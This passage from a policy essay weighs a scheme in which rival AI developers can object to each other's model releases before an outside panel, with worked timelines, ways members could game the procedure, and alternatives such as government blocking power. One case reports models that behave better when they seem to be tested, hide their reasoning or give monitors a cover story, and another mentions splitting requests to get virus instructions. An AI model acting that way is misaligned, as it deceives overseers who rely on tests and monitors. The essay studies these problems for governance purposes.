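B needs to know something about A's model before it can object to it. Full access would show B how good the model is weeks before customers see it, and perhaps how A built it. The test results might also contain instructions for an attack.

Existing proposals protect developers' secrets from auditors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, developers could require compliance auditors to work on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Licensed evaluators would have to report any material limit on their access, and officials could inspect an unredacted report to decide whether a company had removed too much from the public version. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators to disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would otherwise let them publish their concerns.

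These rules are less reliable when the reader works for a competitor. B's engineers could obey a ban on taking notes and still remember which of A's methods worked. It would be safer for B to send its tests to the panel's staff. The staff would run them on A's model without showing them to A, then send B a short result that leaves out the model's answers.

This would work well for fixed questions but badly for testing in which an expert follows up each odd answer with a new prompt. B could also disguise a coding test as a cybersecurity test to find out how strong A's product is. The staff could limit the number of tests and refuse those with no link to a permitted ground. If B's experts had to question the model themselves, the body could bar them from product work for several months afterwards, although B might then not send its best people.

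### One release from notice to outcome

Suppose the body has six members and A wants to release a new model on these terms:

- A gives notice on day 0, and its five rivals have 14 days to review the model.
- Two rivals must object, with evidence of severe harm on a permitted ground.
- An outside panel has 21 days to rule, starting when it receives the second objection.
- If the panel does not rule in time, the objection expires and A may release the model.
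- If the panel upholds the objection, A may release the model once the panel confirms a fix. The block ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it.

If nobody objects, A releases the model on day 14. The wait need not delay the release, because a developer in the government's voluntary framework may already be sharing its model up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could run at the same time.

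Now suppose B finds that users can get working instructions for a more dangerous virus by splitting their request into harmless-looking parts. B objects on day 4. C repeats the test and objects on day 6. The panel's staff get the same result, and the panel upholds the objection on day 20. A trains a filter to recognise the split requests and submits it to the panel on day 50. On day 60, the panel confirms that the filter works, and A releases the model.

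In another case, D and E expect A's model to take their coding customers. They wait until day 14 and then object that the model can find security flaws in software. The panel must determine whether the model finds more serious flaws than models already on sale, which takes the full 21 days. It dismisses the objection on day 35. A has lost three weeks, nearly a quarter of its lead if it was three months ahead, and D and E have had that time to work on their own models.

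The hardest case arises when C and F find that the model behaves better when it seems to know it is being tested. They object on day 14, but nobody can say how the model would behave with real users, and the panel cannot agree. The objection expires on day 35, and A releases the model. Such a case is realistic, since Mills's sources said some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a cover story.

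| Case | Second objection | Panel's decision | Release | Delay beyond the 14-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | None | None | Day 14 | None |
| Sound | Day 6 | Upheld on day 20 | Day 60, with a fix | 46 days |
| Commercial | Day 14 | Dismissed on day 35 | Day 35 | 21 days |
| Uncertain | Day 14 | None by day 35 | Day 35 | 21 days |

Letting the veto expire could be a costly mistake when the panel is uncertain. Suppose the panel sees a 5% chance of $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $500 million, and another 30 days of testing would cost A $300 million. The tests are worth the wait if they would reveal the danger in time. The body could allow one extension, moving the release to day 65, but D and E would then have a reason to make their commercial objection look uncertain.

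### Where members could game the procedure

Rivals can repeat the three-week delay with every model. If A releases four models a year and two rivals contest each one on the last day, A loses 84 days a year even if the panel upholds none of the objections. The pair can change each time, since five rivals can form ten pairs. Publishing each member's record of objections would at least make the pattern visible.

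A rule allowing only one joint objection per model, like Belgium's limit on the alarm bell, would stop rivals from objecting one after another. But the model's developer could get two friendly members to object early with weak evidence. The panel would dismiss their objection, and nobody else could raise a better one. An exception for new evidence would prevent this, but it would lead to arguments over what counts as new.

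Developer A could also submit several models on the same day, knowing that its rivals could not test them all within two weeks. Or it could split a large improvement into updates that each fall below the trigger for review. To catch this, the body would have to compare each update with the last model it reviewed, instead of with the previous update.

Rival developers could trade favours by staying silent about each other's models, and a record of objections would not show this. Outside evaluators with access to the models would be more likely to catch it.

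### Four alternatives

Giving rivals a vote on releases creates problems that an independent body would avoid, so the choice of institution matters here. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that choice was "never the hard part" of regulating AI, which may be true when choosing among regulators.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Main risk of abuse | Accountability |
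|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto with an outside panel | 14 to 35 days unless the panel upholds an objection | Rivals and panel staff | Two rivals can cause a delay | Panel can publish reasons |
| Majority vote of developers | Could end on day 14 | Rivals | The rest combine against the leader, or trade favours | Mainly to each company's owners |
| Rule veto only | No wait for a model that passes the common test | Whoever writes the test | One member keeps a weak test in place | Public can read the rules |
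| Independent evaluator | Weeks, if it has good access | Depends on pay and access | Developers seek a lenient evaluator | Published reviews and a licence |
| Government power to block | Fast in an emergency, slow to set up | Depends on staff and outside evaluators | Political favouritism | Courts, Congress and elections |

A majority vote is better than a veto if the main danger is one obstructive member. With six members, three of the releasing developer's five rivals would have to object, so one or two companies could not stop a release. It offers little protection when one developer is so far ahead that all the others gain by delaying it. Majority voting works best when the members' commercial interests conflict with one another.

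A rule veto would be preferable if developers trusted the common safety test and wanted fast releases. Rivals would not examine individual models, which would also avoid most of the trade-secret problem. The members could limit the veto to proposals that loosen the test, so that no single company could block a stricter standard. However, an outdated test might then survive because one member refused to drop it.

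Independent evaluators would be preferable once they had enough skilled staff and no reason to please the companies they review. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet, and suggests a common fund to pay for one. Evaluators need not have the power to stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan with one OpenAI published the same month, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. Rivals could still send their own tests to the evaluators, which would keep much of the expertise a veto was supposed to provide.

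The strongest of the four is a government power to block releases. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need safety approval because a bad design can kill many people. He earlier preferred transparency rules, because a law written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed what frontier AI could do in cyberattacks. He now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block or reverse releases, though only for the four risks in Anthropic's framework and with protection against political favouritism.

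The framework offers several ways to protect against arbitrary blocks. The agency might have to ask a court for each restriction instead of imposing it directly. It could also be required to point to a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than act on its own view of a model's risk. Each safeguard would make arbitrary blocks less likely but would also slow down justified ones.

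Other developers' leaders want a different body to make the final decision. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Hassabis prefers that his proposed watchdog decide, under federal supervision, while Altman wants an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries. Lifland supports letting the government block releases despite "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He also doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

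The main reason to hesitate about relying on an agency is political. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency will be under political control. He would instead rely on the independent board members of the industry body he proposes, whom the president could not remove.

A government power would be preferable to a veto if it covered internal use and developers outside any veto group, had expert staff, and let companies appeal quickly. Setting it up would take time, since the bill gives officials 180 days to write their main regulations and gives the largest developers up to a year to hire an evaluator after the first suitable one is licensed. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that was exempt from antitrust liability, and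 that federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to companies that followed its standards.
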